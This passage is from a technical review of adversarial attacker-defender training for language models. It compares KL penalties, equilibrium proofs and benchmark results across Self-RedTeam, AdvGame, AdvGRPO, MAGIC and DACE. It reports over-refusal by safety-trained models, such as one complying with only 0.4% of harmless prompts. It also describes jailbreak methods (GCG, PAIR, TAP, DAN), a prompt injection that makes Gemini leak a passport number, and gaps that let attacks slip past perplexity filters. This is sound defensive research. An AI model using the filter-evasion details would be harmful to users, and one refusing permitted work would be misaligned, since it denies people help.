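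### AdvGame at a fixed coefficient

AdvGame includes disguised harmless prompts, but Paulus and colleagues report that their Llama defender's compliance with them still fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, while their Qwen defender's fell only from 100% to 94.4%. They attribute the gap to the Llama attacker, which was too weak to write enough difficult harmless prompts. Adding a varied set of such prompts is a known remedy, but they left it out to study the game on its own. The KL penalty, with β = 0.1, did not prevent the drop.

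β was 0.1 in all their versions, which makes the differences between them useful. With DPO and a judge that compares pairs of answers, the Llama defender's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 29.9 to 32.8. With GRPO and a judge that scores each answer separately, it fell to 18.3, and compliance on the disguised harmless prompts fell to 45.6%. The same β can mean different amounts of restraint under the two algorithms, so this comparison doesn't rule out the KL term as a cause.

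A cleaner comparison changed only the judge. When the Qwen version trained with DPO got its preferences from separate scores instead of direct comparisons, its score on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult open-ended requests, fell from 61.3 to 56.3, and attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 30.8%. Paulus and colleagues suspect that separate scores are easier to exploit. The more reliable reward therefore improved both safety and ability, which a stronger KL penalty usually can't do.

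AdvGame also generates its training text from a moving average of recent weights. Without this averaging, attack success on WildJailbreak rose to 49.5% but the Arena-Hard score stayed at 60.6, so the averaging seems to have mattered mainly for safety.

### Replaying old attacks

A KL penalty can't preserve an ability that the reference model never had. If a defender learns to resist an attack early in training and later forgets how, a penalty for diverging from the original, vulnerable model does nothing to prevent the forgetting and may encourage it. Replaying the attack throughout training can prevent it.

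Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, build such replay into a successor to MAGIC. Every successful attack goes into an archive with a count of successes, s, and failures, f. The program estimates how dangerous the attack still is as

$$\hat p = \frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

and multiplies both counts by 0.9 at the start of each round, so that old results matter less. A new attack starts with one success and an estimate of 0.67. If the defender resists it in the next round, the counts become 0.9 and 1 and the estimate falls to 0.49. If it resists again a round later, the estimate falls to 0.38. The program deletes an attack once its estimate is below 0.45 and its counts add up to more than 2, so one lucky refusal is not enough to remove it here, but two in a row are.

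To choose which attacks to replay, the program draws a random value for each attack from the probability distribution behind its estimate, then picks the attacks with the highest values. Attacks with little evidence have wide distributions, so the program occasionally replays them even when their estimates are low. Defenders in DACE failed on at most 1.88% of prompts from earlier rounds' attackers.

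DACE's defenders also kept their general abilities. The 14-billion-parameter version's AlpacaEval score rose from 38.1 to 41.5, while MAGIC's fell to 31.0. Neither system makes the defender use a reasoning format, so that can't explain MAGIC's drop. Replay may have helped DACE, but DACE also rewards its attacker for covering a wider range of strategies, and Yu and colleagues took the MAGIC scores from the earlier paper. DACE also didn't outperform MAGIC on every model. With Llama, which started at 24.2, DACE finished at 23.1 and MAGIC at 24.1.

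### Different scores for the same starting model

All five systems have trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a defender. The table gives its percentage scores before and after training. The Self-RedTeam column is for the version with supervised data, and the AdvGRPO column is for the one with the larger attacker.

| Measure | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | AdvGRPO | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, disguised harmful prompts | 86.4 → 48.9 | 69.6 → 8.5 | 85.9 → 21.2 | 70.1 → 19.8 | 70.1 → 6.8 |
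| Compliance, disguised harmless prompts | 99.2 → 97.9 | 100 → 94.4 | 99.2 → 88.8 | 99.2 → 96.8 | 99.2 → 99.4 |
| Compliance, XSTest | 94.8 → 96.0 | 82.4 → 81.2 | 95.6 → 93.6 | 94.0 → 94.5 | 94.0 → 94.0 |
| MMLU | 71.7 → 71.9 | 71.8 → 71.8 | 73.5 → 73.3 | 73.3 → 73.5 | 73.3 → 73.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.4 → 34.9 | 29.9 → 27.6 | Not reported | 33.7 → 33.2 | 33.7 → 36.0 |

The two teams started from the same model but used different judges and settings, and their starting scores differ by up to 17 points. Bullwinkel and colleagues copied AdvGame's XSTest score of 81.2% into a table where the original model scores 95.6%. That comparison suggests severe over-refusal, but in Paulus and colleagues' own measurements the defender lost only 1.2 points.

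Tests of the same system also disagree. Liu and colleagues found that Self-RedTeam left the 7-billion-parameter model's score on ARC-Challenge, a science exam, unchanged. When Paulus and colleagues tested a checkpoint that Liu and colleagues supplied, it scored 80.0%, compared with 89.8% for the original model.

Making these systems safer doesn't seem to have reduced their abilities much. DACE has the lowest attack success in the table and the largest gain on AlpacaEval. Its safety figure comes from the same judge that supplied its training reward, so that figure probably overstates how safe DACE is, although Yu and colleagues report that DACE kept its lead over MAGIC under two other judges. Against AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack it had not trained on, the defender still failed 42.8% of the time according to GPT-4o, down from 75.0%.

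### Over-refusal in latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training trains a model to behave safely while an adversary disturbs its internal activations instead of its prompts. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a Llama model trained this way had an attack success rate of 13.8% on WildJailbreak, better than the 19.2% of a Self-RedTeam model with supervised data. But it complied with only 0.4% of XSTest's harmless questions, while the Self-RedTeam model complied with 94.8%.

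The Qwen version complied with only 55.2% of harmless prompts, but its AlpacaEval score was 32.2, close to the original's 35.0. A general test can therefore miss severe over-refusal, just as MMLU can miss a drop in writing quality.

The 0.4% figure may not be typical of the method. Paulus and colleagues tested a released checkpoint based on the slightly older Llama 3 8B, and it complied with 62.0% of the same questions. AdvGame's Llama defender complied with 88.0%, but it failed on 42.0% of a set of well-known role-play jailbreaks that never succeeded against the latent method. These comparisons are a good reason to measure compliance alongside safety, but they provide almost no evidence about the KL term, because the methods differ in nearly every other respect too.

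### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of the co-training comparisons isolates the effect of the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues varied the reasoning format, the supervised data and the attacker, but kept β at 0.01. Paulus and colleagues varied the algorithm, the judge and the averaging, but kept β at 0.1. Bullwinkel and colleagues removed three parts of AdvGRPO in turn: the separate normalisation of rewards, the long alternating phases and the attacker's head start. Across these runs, MMLU stayed between 73.3% and 73.5%, and XSTest compliance between 95.6% and 96.9%. But every run included the KL penalty, the harmless data, the helpfulness reward and the adapters, and any of these four could have kept the scores steady.

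Comparing systems doesn't help much either. AdvGRPO has a larger β than Self-RedTeam, but it also uses a different estimator, a richer reward and adapters.

A factorial experiment would test every combination of the likely causes:

- **KL penalty:** β at 0, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2 for the defender, using k1 in the reward.
- **Harmless data:** either none, or half of each batch with a helpfulness reward.
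- **Adapters:** either adapters or training of all the weights, with the learning rate tuned separately for each.

That makes 16 combinations, or 48 runs with three seeds each. Self-RedTeam's runs took two to four hours on four H200 GPUs. If these runs take about as long, the whole experiment would take four to eight days on the same hardware, plus time for evaluation.

The defenders should have no reasoning format, since its effect could obscure the other effects. They should first train on the same fixed set of attacks. In co-training, a defender that refuses everything would leave its attacker with nothing to learn from, so the runs would differ in their attacks as well as their settings. Later runs could repeat the most informative combinations with an attacker that also learns.

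A strong penalty can preserve the defender's abilities by preventing it from learning, so a fair experiment would compare checkpoints with equal attack success. At each level of safety, it would compare their scores on AlpacaEval and IFEval and their compliance with plain and disguised harmless requests.

Suppose that raising β from 0 to 0.05 lifts AlpacaEval from 15 to 27 without harmless data, but only from 35 to 36 with it. A designer with good data could then almost do without the penalty. If the penalty instead added 12 points in both cases, the data and the penalty would protect different things, and a defender should have both. If adapters kept AlpacaEval near 35 without the data or the penalty, much of the benefit that seems to come from those two in AdvGRPO would come from the adapters.

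A follow-up could compare Self-RedTeam's supervised examples with a KL penalty on the same ordinary prompts. The supervised loss takes little compute because it needs only a stored set of the original model's answers. But unlike a KL penalty computed on the defender's own answers, it can't directly penalize a strange new answer that the defender has started to give.

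## What the two penalties do to the equilibrium of the game

When the attacker and defender both learn, each one's best policy depends on what the other is doing. The natural end point of training is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither player gains by changing alone. Write J_A and J_D for the players' objectives, including any penalties. The pair (π_A\*, π_D\*) is an equilibrium if, for every other π_A and π_D,

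$$J_A(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*)\ge J_A(\pi_A,\pi_D^*)\quad\text{and}\quad J_D(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*)\ge J_D(\pi_A^*,\pi_D)$$

The safety theorem of Liu and colleagues leaves out KL penalties, while the uniqueness argument of Paulus and colleagues depends on them.

### A safety proof without penalties

In Liu and colleagues' theorem, a judge scores each exchange between −1 and 1. A harmful answer scores −1 and a safe one scores at least 0. The defender maximizes the average score and the attacker minimizes it. The theorem says that at equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely, even prompts the attacker never sends. The proof is by contradiction:

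1. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender answers some prompt harmfully.
2. An attacker that always sent this prompt would bring the average score down to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the equilibrium score is also −1.
3. A defender that refuses everything scores at least 0 against any attacker. The defender would therefore gain by switching to that policy, so the pair was not an equilibrium.

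The last step holds only if a refusal scores at least zero. In Self-RedTeam's actual reward, refusing a harmless prompt earns the harmlessness reward minus the refusal reward, and answering it harmfully earns the negative of that amount. A refusal therefore scores higher than a harmful answer only if harmlessness has the larger weight, and both score zero if the weights are equal.

The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, whereas a language model samples its answers. For a defender that samples, the same steps show only that its average score on every prompt is at least zero. Suppose the best answer to prompt A is a refusal, which scores 0, while a helpful and safe answer to prompt B scores 1. The attacker always sends A. The defender refuses A but would answer B harmfully half the time, so that B also averages zero. This is an equilibrium because the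 attacker has no reason to switch to B, and the defender gains nothing by improving its answers to a prompt it never receives.

A KL penalty on the attacker closes this gap because the attacker then has at least a small chance of sending any prompt that its reference model could write. The defender therefore gains by improving its answer to each of these prompts.

Liu and colleagues note that the theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training will reach one. Their training also uses rewards for correct formatting and faithfulness to the seed, and these rewards are not part of the theorem's payoff. They treat them as constraints on the policies each player may use, enforced by soft penalties weighted by λ. As λ grows, the game approaches the constrained game. However, one constraint forbids the defender from refusing harmless prompts, which rules out the refuse-everything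 policy in step 3. A policy of refusing only harmful prompts could replace it in the proof, if the model can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The KL term does not fit this scheme because it is zero only for the reference model, whereas a formatting penalty is zero for any policy that follows the format, however large λ is. A huge β would therefore keep both players where they started. β has to shrink to zero to recover the theorem's game.

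### A uniqueness argument with penalties on both players

Paulus and colleagues find the equilibrium by working backwards from the defender's move:

1. For a given prompt, the defender's average reward is linear in its answer probabilities. The KL penalty is strongly convex in them, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. The reward minus the penalty is therefore strongly concave, like a dome, and has a single peak. This gives one best set of answer probabilities for each prompt, however often the attacker sends it.
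2. Once the defender's answers are fixed, every attack prompt has a definite average reward. The attacker's problem then has the same shape, so it also has exactly one solution.

Without the penalty, if two prompts worked equally well, any mixture of them would be optimal. The argument also holds for games that are not zero-sum, such as AdvGame.

It does require the defender to know the seed. The defender's reward depends on whether the seed was harmful, but the trained defender sees only the rewritten prompt and, as Paulus and colleagues acknowledge, has to infer whether the seed was harmful. Suppose the attacker writes the same prompt for some harmful and some harmless seeds, and the defender earns 1 for refusing when the seed is harmful or answering when it is harmless, and −1 otherwise. Refusing then earns 1.6 more on average than answering if 90% of the copies come from harmful seeds,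 and 1.6 less if only 10% do.

The defender's best reply now depends on the attacker's policy, so step 1 fails. An equilibrium still exists if prompts and answers have a maximum length. With the penalties, each player's best reply is unique and changes smoothly with the other's policy, so a standard fixed-point theorem applies. Proving that the equilibrium is unique would take a further argument.

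Paulus and colleagues also assume "tabular" policies, which have a separate, freely adjustable probability for every answer to every prompt. A neural network has far fewer weights than such a table has entries, so changing one answer usually changes others. The objective is also no longer concave as a function of the weights. Take a toy defender with two weights, a and b, that refuses an attack with probability σ(ab), where σ is the logistic function. The weights (2, 3) and (−2, −3) give the same policy, with a refusal rate of 99.8%, while their midpoint, (0, 0), gives 50%. If the 99.8% policy is the best one, the objective has two peaks with a dip between them. In a large network, gradient training may also stop at a point that is not the best policy.

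### From a guarantee to a bound

Because a KL penalty always leaves some probability on harmful answers, the theorem's guarantee becomes a bound. Suppose every safe answer to prompt x earns at least Δ more than every harmful one, and the reference model answers x safely with probability S(x). The equilibrium probability of a harmful answer is then at most

$$\frac{e^{-\Delta/\beta_D}}{S(x)}$$

With Δ = 1 and β_D = 0.1, the numerator is about 1/22,000. The bound then keeps the rate of harmful answers below 1% for any prompt that the reference answers safely at least once in 220 tries. For a prompt that the reference answers safely only once in 100,000 tries, the bound is above 1 and rules nothing out. As β_D approaches zero, the bound approaches zero for every prompt to which the reference ever gives a safe answer.

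The reward gap Δ depends on the training method. AdvGame's DPO version infers it from the judge's choices. If the judge prefers the safe answer 99% of the time, the implied gap is log 99, or about 4.6, and at β = 0.1 the numerator falls to about 10⁻²⁰. If the judge always prefers the safe answer, the implied gap is infinite. Paulus and colleagues note that DPO's implied rewards have no upper limit and can outweigh the KL term. A coefficient of 0.1 may therefore leave AdvGame much closer to the unpenalized game than a method with scores between 0 and 1 would be.

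### Different coefficients for the two players

The two coefficients affect the equilibrium differently. Suppose the attacker can write a common attack, which makes up 99.9% of its reference model's prompts, and a rare one, which makes up 0.1%. The reference defender answers the common attack harmfully half the time and the rare one 99,999 times in 100,000. A harmful answer earns the attacker 1 and costs the defender 1, while a safe answer earns both zero. The equilibrium is then:

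| β_A | β_D | Attacker's use of the rare attack | Harmful answers to the rare attack | Harmful answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5% | 82% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 78% | 82% | 64% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.00002% |

Raising β_A from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the share of harmful answers in the game from 64% to 0.4%, but only because the attacker uses the rare attack less often. The defender is just as vulnerable to it as before, and a hostile user has no KL penalty to discourage its use. A low attack success rate during co-training can therefore come from a tightly constrained attacker rather than a robust defender. Lowering β_D removes the defender's vulnerability to the attack.

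In a tabular game, β_A has no effect on how the defender responds to a given prompt. In real training it probably does, because a neural defender will be slow to learn to resist the rare attack if it appears in only 0.5% of the training examples.

Self-RedTeam and AdvGame each use the same coefficient for both players. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave AdvGRPO's defender a smaller coefficient (0.05) than its attacker (0.1). That is the better direction for safety in this example, but they did not compare other pairs of values.

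*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) covers games in which the players have different coefficients and reference policies. It proves that in a two-player zero-sum game, the average of each player's policies over all of training approaches an equilibrium of the penalized game. The final checkpoint is only the last of these policies, so using the average exactly would mean storing the old models and picking one at random for each answer.

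### One shared model or two separate ones

The definition of equilibrium assumes that one player can change while the other stays the same. Self-RedTeam's players share their weights, so an update that improves the attacker can also change the defender. This wouldn't matter in a tabular model, where the two roles' different instructions would put them in different rows of the table. In a network, Paulus and colleagues argue, sharing weights can mix up the two objectives and may lead the attacker to refuse to write attacks. Liu and colleagues found it particularly important to normalize the two roles' scores separately so that one model could learn from opposing rewards.

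Sharing weights also gives both players the same reference model, at least in Self-RedTeam, where the reference is the initial checkpoint. With separate models, a designer can keep the attacker close to a model that will write attacks and the defender close to a well-behaved assistant. AdvGame does this for Llama. The ordinary model refused to write attacks, so Paulus and colleagues started the attacker from an "abliterated" version, modified to remove its refusals.

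These papers do not isolate the effect of sharing weights. AdvGame's GRPO version resembles Self-RedTeam with separate models, and its defender was safer than Self-RedTeam's on most tests, but it also uses different rewards and a different β.

### How a penalty can stop the players going in circles

Even when an equilibrium exists, training may not find it. Suppose the attacker can disguise a request as a story or a work memo. It puts harmful requests in one form and harmless requests in the other, and the defender chooses which form to refuse. If the harmful requests are in stories, the defender learns to refuse stories. The attacker then moves them to memos, the defender learns to refuse memos, and the cycle starts again. In equilibrium, both choose at random, but players that simply follow their own gradients can circle around that equilibrium or drift away from it.

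Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, prove that a penalty can stop this cycling in two-player zero-sum games. In their method, magnetic mirror descent, each player updates its policy by solving

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_\pi\left\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[q_t]-\alpha D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})-\frac{1}{\eta}D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\right\}$$

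Here q_t is the average payoff of each option against the opponent's current policy, α has the same role as β, and η is the step size. The α term keeps pulling the policy towards a fixed reference, called the magnet, while the η term limits how far one update can move the policy.

If the step size η is small enough, each update shrinks the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policies by a factor of at least 1 + ηα. For a game with a single move each and payoffs between −1 and 1, the proof requires η to be at most α. At the largest allowed step size, the divergence is guaranteed to halve within about 70 updates at α = 0.1 and about 6,900 at α = 0.01, so a penalty ten times weaker makes the guaranteed rate about a hundred times slower. For comparison, Self-RedTeam trains for 200 steps at β = 0.01, and AdvGame for at most 1,000 at β = 0.1. The comparison is rough, because the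 theorem assumes exact updates to a tabular policy and actual convergence may be faster than the guarantee.

The method converges faster, but with a fixed reference it reaches a quantal response equilibrium, in which better options get more probability and worse ones keep some. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that such a policy is always exploitable, meaning an opponent with no penalty could gain by playing its best reply.

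### Whether the proofs cover language models

The closest theory for language models concerns a model that plays against itself. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) look for a policy whose answers people would prefer to those of any other policy. They prove that with a KL penalty this game has exactly one equilibrium, and that the latest policy of their algorithm, Nash-MD, converges to it. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the equilibrium is unique because the penalty makes the payoff strictly concave for one player and strictly convex for the other. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that in such a game, each mirror-descent update multiplies the divergence from equilibrium by at most 1 − ηβ. *RSPO* (2025) adds a choice of penalties to self-play training and also proves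 convergence.

*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) proves that, in games with several turns, the latest policy converges when the players learn from a fixed dataset. Such games are closer to a conversation between attacker and defender, but in co-training the players produce new data as they learn.

These results apply only partly to red-team training. AdvGame is not zero-sum, and its defender incurs the KL penalty only on prompts that the attacker sends, so the attacker's policy affects the size of the defender's penalty. In Sokota and colleagues' theorem, each player's penalty depends only on its own policy. Sokota and colleagues report convergence in experiments, but do not prove it, for games in which players apply the penalty separately at each decision, as AdvGame's defender does.

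A bigger gap is that most of this theory does not cover neural networks. Munos and colleagues' proof is for tabular policies, though they tested network versions on a summarization task. Sokota and colleagues tested networks on small board games and reduced an estimate of exploitability. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the theory of magnetic mirror descent does not yet extend to policies with shared parameters. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves convergence for parameterized policies trained with an online form of IPO, but for preference games, not for separate attackers and defenders. It also notes that less is known about KL penalties in that setting. The theory makes it plausible that a penalty steadies co-training, but it doesn't guarantee that two large language models will reach an equilibrium.

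### Training on data from averaged models

In Nash-MD, the current policy plays against a mixture of itself and the reference model:

$$\pi_t^{mix}(y)\propto \pi_t(y)^{a}\,\pi_{ref}(y)^{1-a}$$

where a is between 0 and 1. Sampling whole texts from this mixture is impractical for a language model, so Munos and colleagues also tried a moving average of the model's past weights. AdvGame uses the same idea for both players. Averaged copies write the training prompts and answers, and the program updates each copy's weights w̄ after every step:

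$$\bar w_{t+1}=(1-\gamma)\,\bar w_t+\gamma\,w_t$$

The KL reference in the loss stays fixed. When training ends, Paulus and colleagues keep the averaged copies as the final attacker and defender.

The paper sets γ to 0.95. With the formula as printed, each copy would take 95% of its weights from the current model and hardly lag behind it. But the paper calls γ a decay rate, which usually means the share of the old average kept at each step. Then the copy would lag by about 19 steps, which better fits the large effect of averaging. After 100 steps, the starting model would make up only 0.6% of the average, so the copies would soon stop resembling Nash-MD's mixture with the reference model.

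Paulus and colleagues tested averaging on the Qwen defender. The table shows attack success rates on two sets of disguised harmful prompts.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, averaged copies | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| DPO, averaged copies, attacker not trained to jailbreak | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| DPO, current models | 19.9% | 49.5% |
| GRPO, current models | 14.9% | 22.3% |
| GRPO, averaged copies | 33.6% | 55.6% |

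With DPO, averaging mattered more than training the attacker to break the defender, but with GRPO, averaging made the defender much less safe. A likely reason is that DPO can learn from a pair of answers regardless of which model wrote them, whereas GRPO works best on the current model's own answers. Without averaging, GRPO produced a safer defender than DPO did, so DPO's advantage in AdvGame seems to depend on averaging.

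AdvGame also compares attack prompts using the better of the defender's two answers to each prompt. The attacker therefore trains against a slightly improved defender, an idea Paulus and colleagues take from optimistic algorithms for finding equilibria. The change slightly improved the final defender.

### Moving the reference model itself

A designer could also update the reference model in the KL penalty. Regularized Nash dynamics, a method for zero-sum games, periodically replaces the reference with the current policy. Against a fixed opponent, each full round multiplies the policy by another factor of e^(R/β), so after k rounds the policy is optimal for a coefficient of β/k relative to the starting model. The penalty still limits how far the policy moves in one round, but it no longer keeps the policy near the starting model.

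*Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) credits Perolat and colleagues with showing that updating the reference, or gradually weakening the penalty, leads to a Nash equilibrium of the game without the penalty. *NashDreamer* reports no known proof of this for magnetic mirror descent. The two methods apply the penalty in different places. Regularized Nash dynamics adds it to the reward in a way that keeps the game zero-sum, while magnetic mirror descent adds it to the policy update.

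A moving reference would help the defender give up harmful answers to attacks, but it would also protect the defender's old skills less. The effect on the attacker could be worse. In the earlier three-prompt example, an attacker with β = 0.1 writes gibberish 5% of the time. If we made that attacker the new reference and trained again, the rate would rise to 75%, the same as for β = 0.05.

Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and AdvGRPO all keep the original reference model. AdvGRPO computes the reference probabilities with its adapters switched off, so they come from the unchanged starting model.

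### Stable training and equilibrium

Paulus and colleagues found GRPO unstable in AdvGame. The players' rewards fluctuated strongly, and the defender's reward on validation prompts declined. They caution that better tuning or better rewards might fix this. Bullwinkel and colleagues later trained both players stably with GRPO, using three random seeds for the full AdvGRPO method and for each of three simplified versions.

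| Version | WildJailbreak attack success, mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.8% | 5.4 |
| Players alternate every step, not every 10 | 22.9% | 6.6 |
| Rewards not normalized separately | 30.4% | 14.9 |
| Attacker without prior training | 32.1% | 16.9 |

Alternating more often made little difference. Without prior training, the attacker was too weak, so the defender won easily and had little to learn from. None of the three changes made training unstable, but two made the final defender's safety vary much more between seeds. AdvGame and AdvGRPO both apply a KL penalty to both players, so the presence of the penalty can't be why only one of them was stable. They differ in their judges, rewards and use of adapters, among other things.

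Steady rewards do not prove that the players have reached an equilibrium. AdvGRPO's rewards levelled off after about 500 steps, but its attacker was using only a narrow range of disguises. The defender trained against the larger attacker still failed on 24% of a set of well-known role-play jailbreaks, so effective attacks remained that the attacker may never have tried.

A direct test would freeze the defender and train several new attackers against it, with the same reference and β_A as before. If any of them earned a higher penalized reward than the original attacker, the players had not reached an equilibrium. Training more attackers with a smaller β_A would then show how much of the defender's apparent safety came from the attacker's penalty. (A full test would also train new defenders against the frozen attacker.)

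Paulus and colleagues report a partial version of this test, using PAIR and TAP, two methods in which a language model repeatedly revises its prompts based on the defender's answers. Against AdvGame's Qwen defender, PAIR succeeded on 7.2% of harmful requests and TAP on 10.0%, while AdvGame's own attacker succeeded on 11.3% with ten attempts per request. PAIR and TAP therefore found no large weakness that the trained attacker had missed, but neither trains its attacker, so a newly trained one might still do better.

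## Whether training against fluent attacks leaves unnatural attacks uncovered

A KL penalty that keeps the attacker's text readable also limits which attacks the defender trains on. Suppose an attack ends in 20 random-looking tokens with a perplexity of 1,000 under the attacker's reference model. The reference model would write that exact ending about once in 10⁶⁰ tries. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can make a prompt at most 22,000 times as likely as it is under the reference model. The attacker will therefore almost never write such an ending unless an astronomical number of them work.

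Lowering β may not help much. At Self-RedTeam's β of 0.01, the best policy could in theory include such endings, but an attacker learns only from prompts it samples and starts from a model that doesn't write them. When Kwon and colleagues removed the reference model, their attackers wrote gibberish, but none of it succeeded.

Paulus and colleagues accept this gap. AdvGame covers attacks in natural language, and they leave the rest to filters that block text with high perplexity. But a filter is a separate defence with its own errors, and it may block harmless code, uncommon languages and text with typing errors, which can also have high perplexity. These errors would matter less if a defender trained on fluent attacks also resisted unnatural ones.

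### Resistance to optimised strings

Paulus and colleagues tested this with GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which uses the defender's weights to search for attack strings that are usually unreadable. PAIR and TAP write readable prompts. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench requests.

| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
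| Qwen, AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |
| Llama, original | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% |
| Llama, AdvGame | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% |

Training against fluent attacks gave some protection against unnatural ones. AdvGame cut GCG's success by 59% on Qwen and 43% on Llama, and PAIR's by 84% and 79%. However, about a quarter of the harmful requests still succeeded with GCG, and AdvGame, which did much better than Self-RedTeam against readable attacks, did no better against GCG. Improving a defender's resistance to fluent attacks therefore doesn't reliably improve its resistance to optimised strings.

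GCG may also have failed because training made working strings harder to find without eliminating them. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) suggests a similar effect as a possible reason why attacks optimised against a defended Gemini model sometimes did worse than attacks optimised against the undefended model and then reused. Testing the trained defenders on the strings that GCG found against the original Qwen and Llama models would help check this and take little compute.

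### Readable attacks from outside the training

Defenders can also fail on fluent attacks that differ from those in training. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AdvGRPO, with the larger attacker, cut attack success from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench and from 23.7% to 1.7% on WildGuardTest. On DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a set of older hand-written role-play jailbreaks, attack success fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. They suspect the attacker's narrow range of disguises explains the smaller drop, and suggest adding jailbreaks in other styles from outside sources.

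On DAN, AdvGame reduced attack success from 36.3% to 10.3% for Qwen, but only from 49.3% to 42.0% for Llama. Liu and colleagues report a fall from 39.0% to 22.2% for Self-RedTeam's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, while Paulus and colleagues measured 36.3% both before and after training. The version of Self-RedTeam without supervised data did much better in Liu and colleagues' tests, with an attack success rate of 5.8%, as it had on WildJailbreak.

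Liu and colleagues also ran three attack methods that Self-RedTeam had not trained on. On the same Qwen model, PAIR's success rate fell from 30.5% to 18.5%. The rate for AutoDAN, which evolves prompts by repeated selection and mutation, fell from 55.5% to 33.6%. The rate for X-Teaming, which spreads a harmful request over several turns, fell only from 88% to 80%, or four requests out of 50, possibly because Self-RedTeam trains on single exchanges. None of these tests covers unnatural text, since even AutoDAN, which optimises its prompts, keeps them readable.

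### How a perplexity filter works

A perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns too low a probability. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested two versions. The simple one flags a text if its overall perplexity exceeds a threshold. The windowed one measures short stretches separately and flags the text if any of them exceeds the threshold. Suppose an email contains 200 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20, followed by 20 strange ones with a perplexity of 3,000. A simple filter would probably allow the email because its overall perplexity is only about 32, but a window over the last 20 tokens would measure 3,000.

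Both versions of the filter caught nearly all of the GCG prompts. When Jain and colleagues made GCG favour low perplexity as well, the windowed filter still caught about 80% of its prompts, and the attack worked no better than the plain harmful request. But the simple version also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed one flagged 9%. Jain and colleagues considered this too many to reject, and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences instead.

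Paulus and colleagues cite a different early proposal, Alon and Kamfonas's *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (2023), which found a simple perplexity threshold inadequate. Some ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times as high as attacks did, especially short prompts and those containing code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. GCG prompts are usually longer, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on perplexity and length. It caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts in the test set, but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks.

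### How reliable the filters are

The Gemini tests are the best recent evidence. The researchers hid instructions in an email to make Gemini 1.5 leak a user's passport number, and set the filter to flag 1% of harmless emails. The filter caught 75% of the unreadable attacks on the smaller model and 68.75% on the larger one, but none of the fluent attacks on either. The samples were probably small, since 68.75% is exactly 11 out of 16. Checking windows of 20 tokens raised the detection rate to about 90% at the same false alarm rate. The researchers warn that one threshold may not suit all topics, because code, web addresses and mathematics tend to score high.

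NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the documentation for a filter that developers can add to their products, reports much better figures. The filter measures the perplexity of the beginning and end of each input separately. It caught 49 of 50 GCG-style attacks, with false alarms on 0.04% of other prompts. However, NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 attacks, which guaranteed that the filter would catch 49 of them, so a fair test would need new attacks. NVIDIA intends the filter only for English and expects significantly more false alarms on other languages and code.

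Even a low false alarm rate matters when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million prompts contain optimised strings. With NVIDIA's figures, the filter would catch 98 of them and flag 400 ordinary prompts. With the Gemini filter's 75% detection and 1% false alarms, it would catch 75 and flag about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Blocking all the flagged prompts would annoy many users, but running a second check on them might be practical.

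A single typing error can greatly increase a sentence's perplexity. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a four-word sentence calling a film good, which has a perplexity of 137 under GPT-2. Changing "good" to "bad" raises it to 237, while adding a "d" to "good" raises it to 1,045. NVIDIA's filter checks only inputs of more than 20 words, which avoids some of the false alarms that typing errors cause.

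Perplexity filters can't replace training on fluent attacks. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 fluent attack records at any of five thresholds. AdvGame's plan uses the filter only for unnatural text, so this result doesn't count against it.

### Text that neither defence covers

A more serious problem for the plan is text that is too odd for the attacker to write but not odd enough for the filter to flag. NVIDIA's default threshold is a perplexity of about 1,846, while Self-RedTeam's attacks had a perplexity of about 25. Even without a fluency penalty, the optimised prompts in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* averaged only 949, so many might pass the filter. These figures come from different tests, and *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexities from different language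 models are not comparable. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but closing it would require a very low threshold, which would cause more false alarms.

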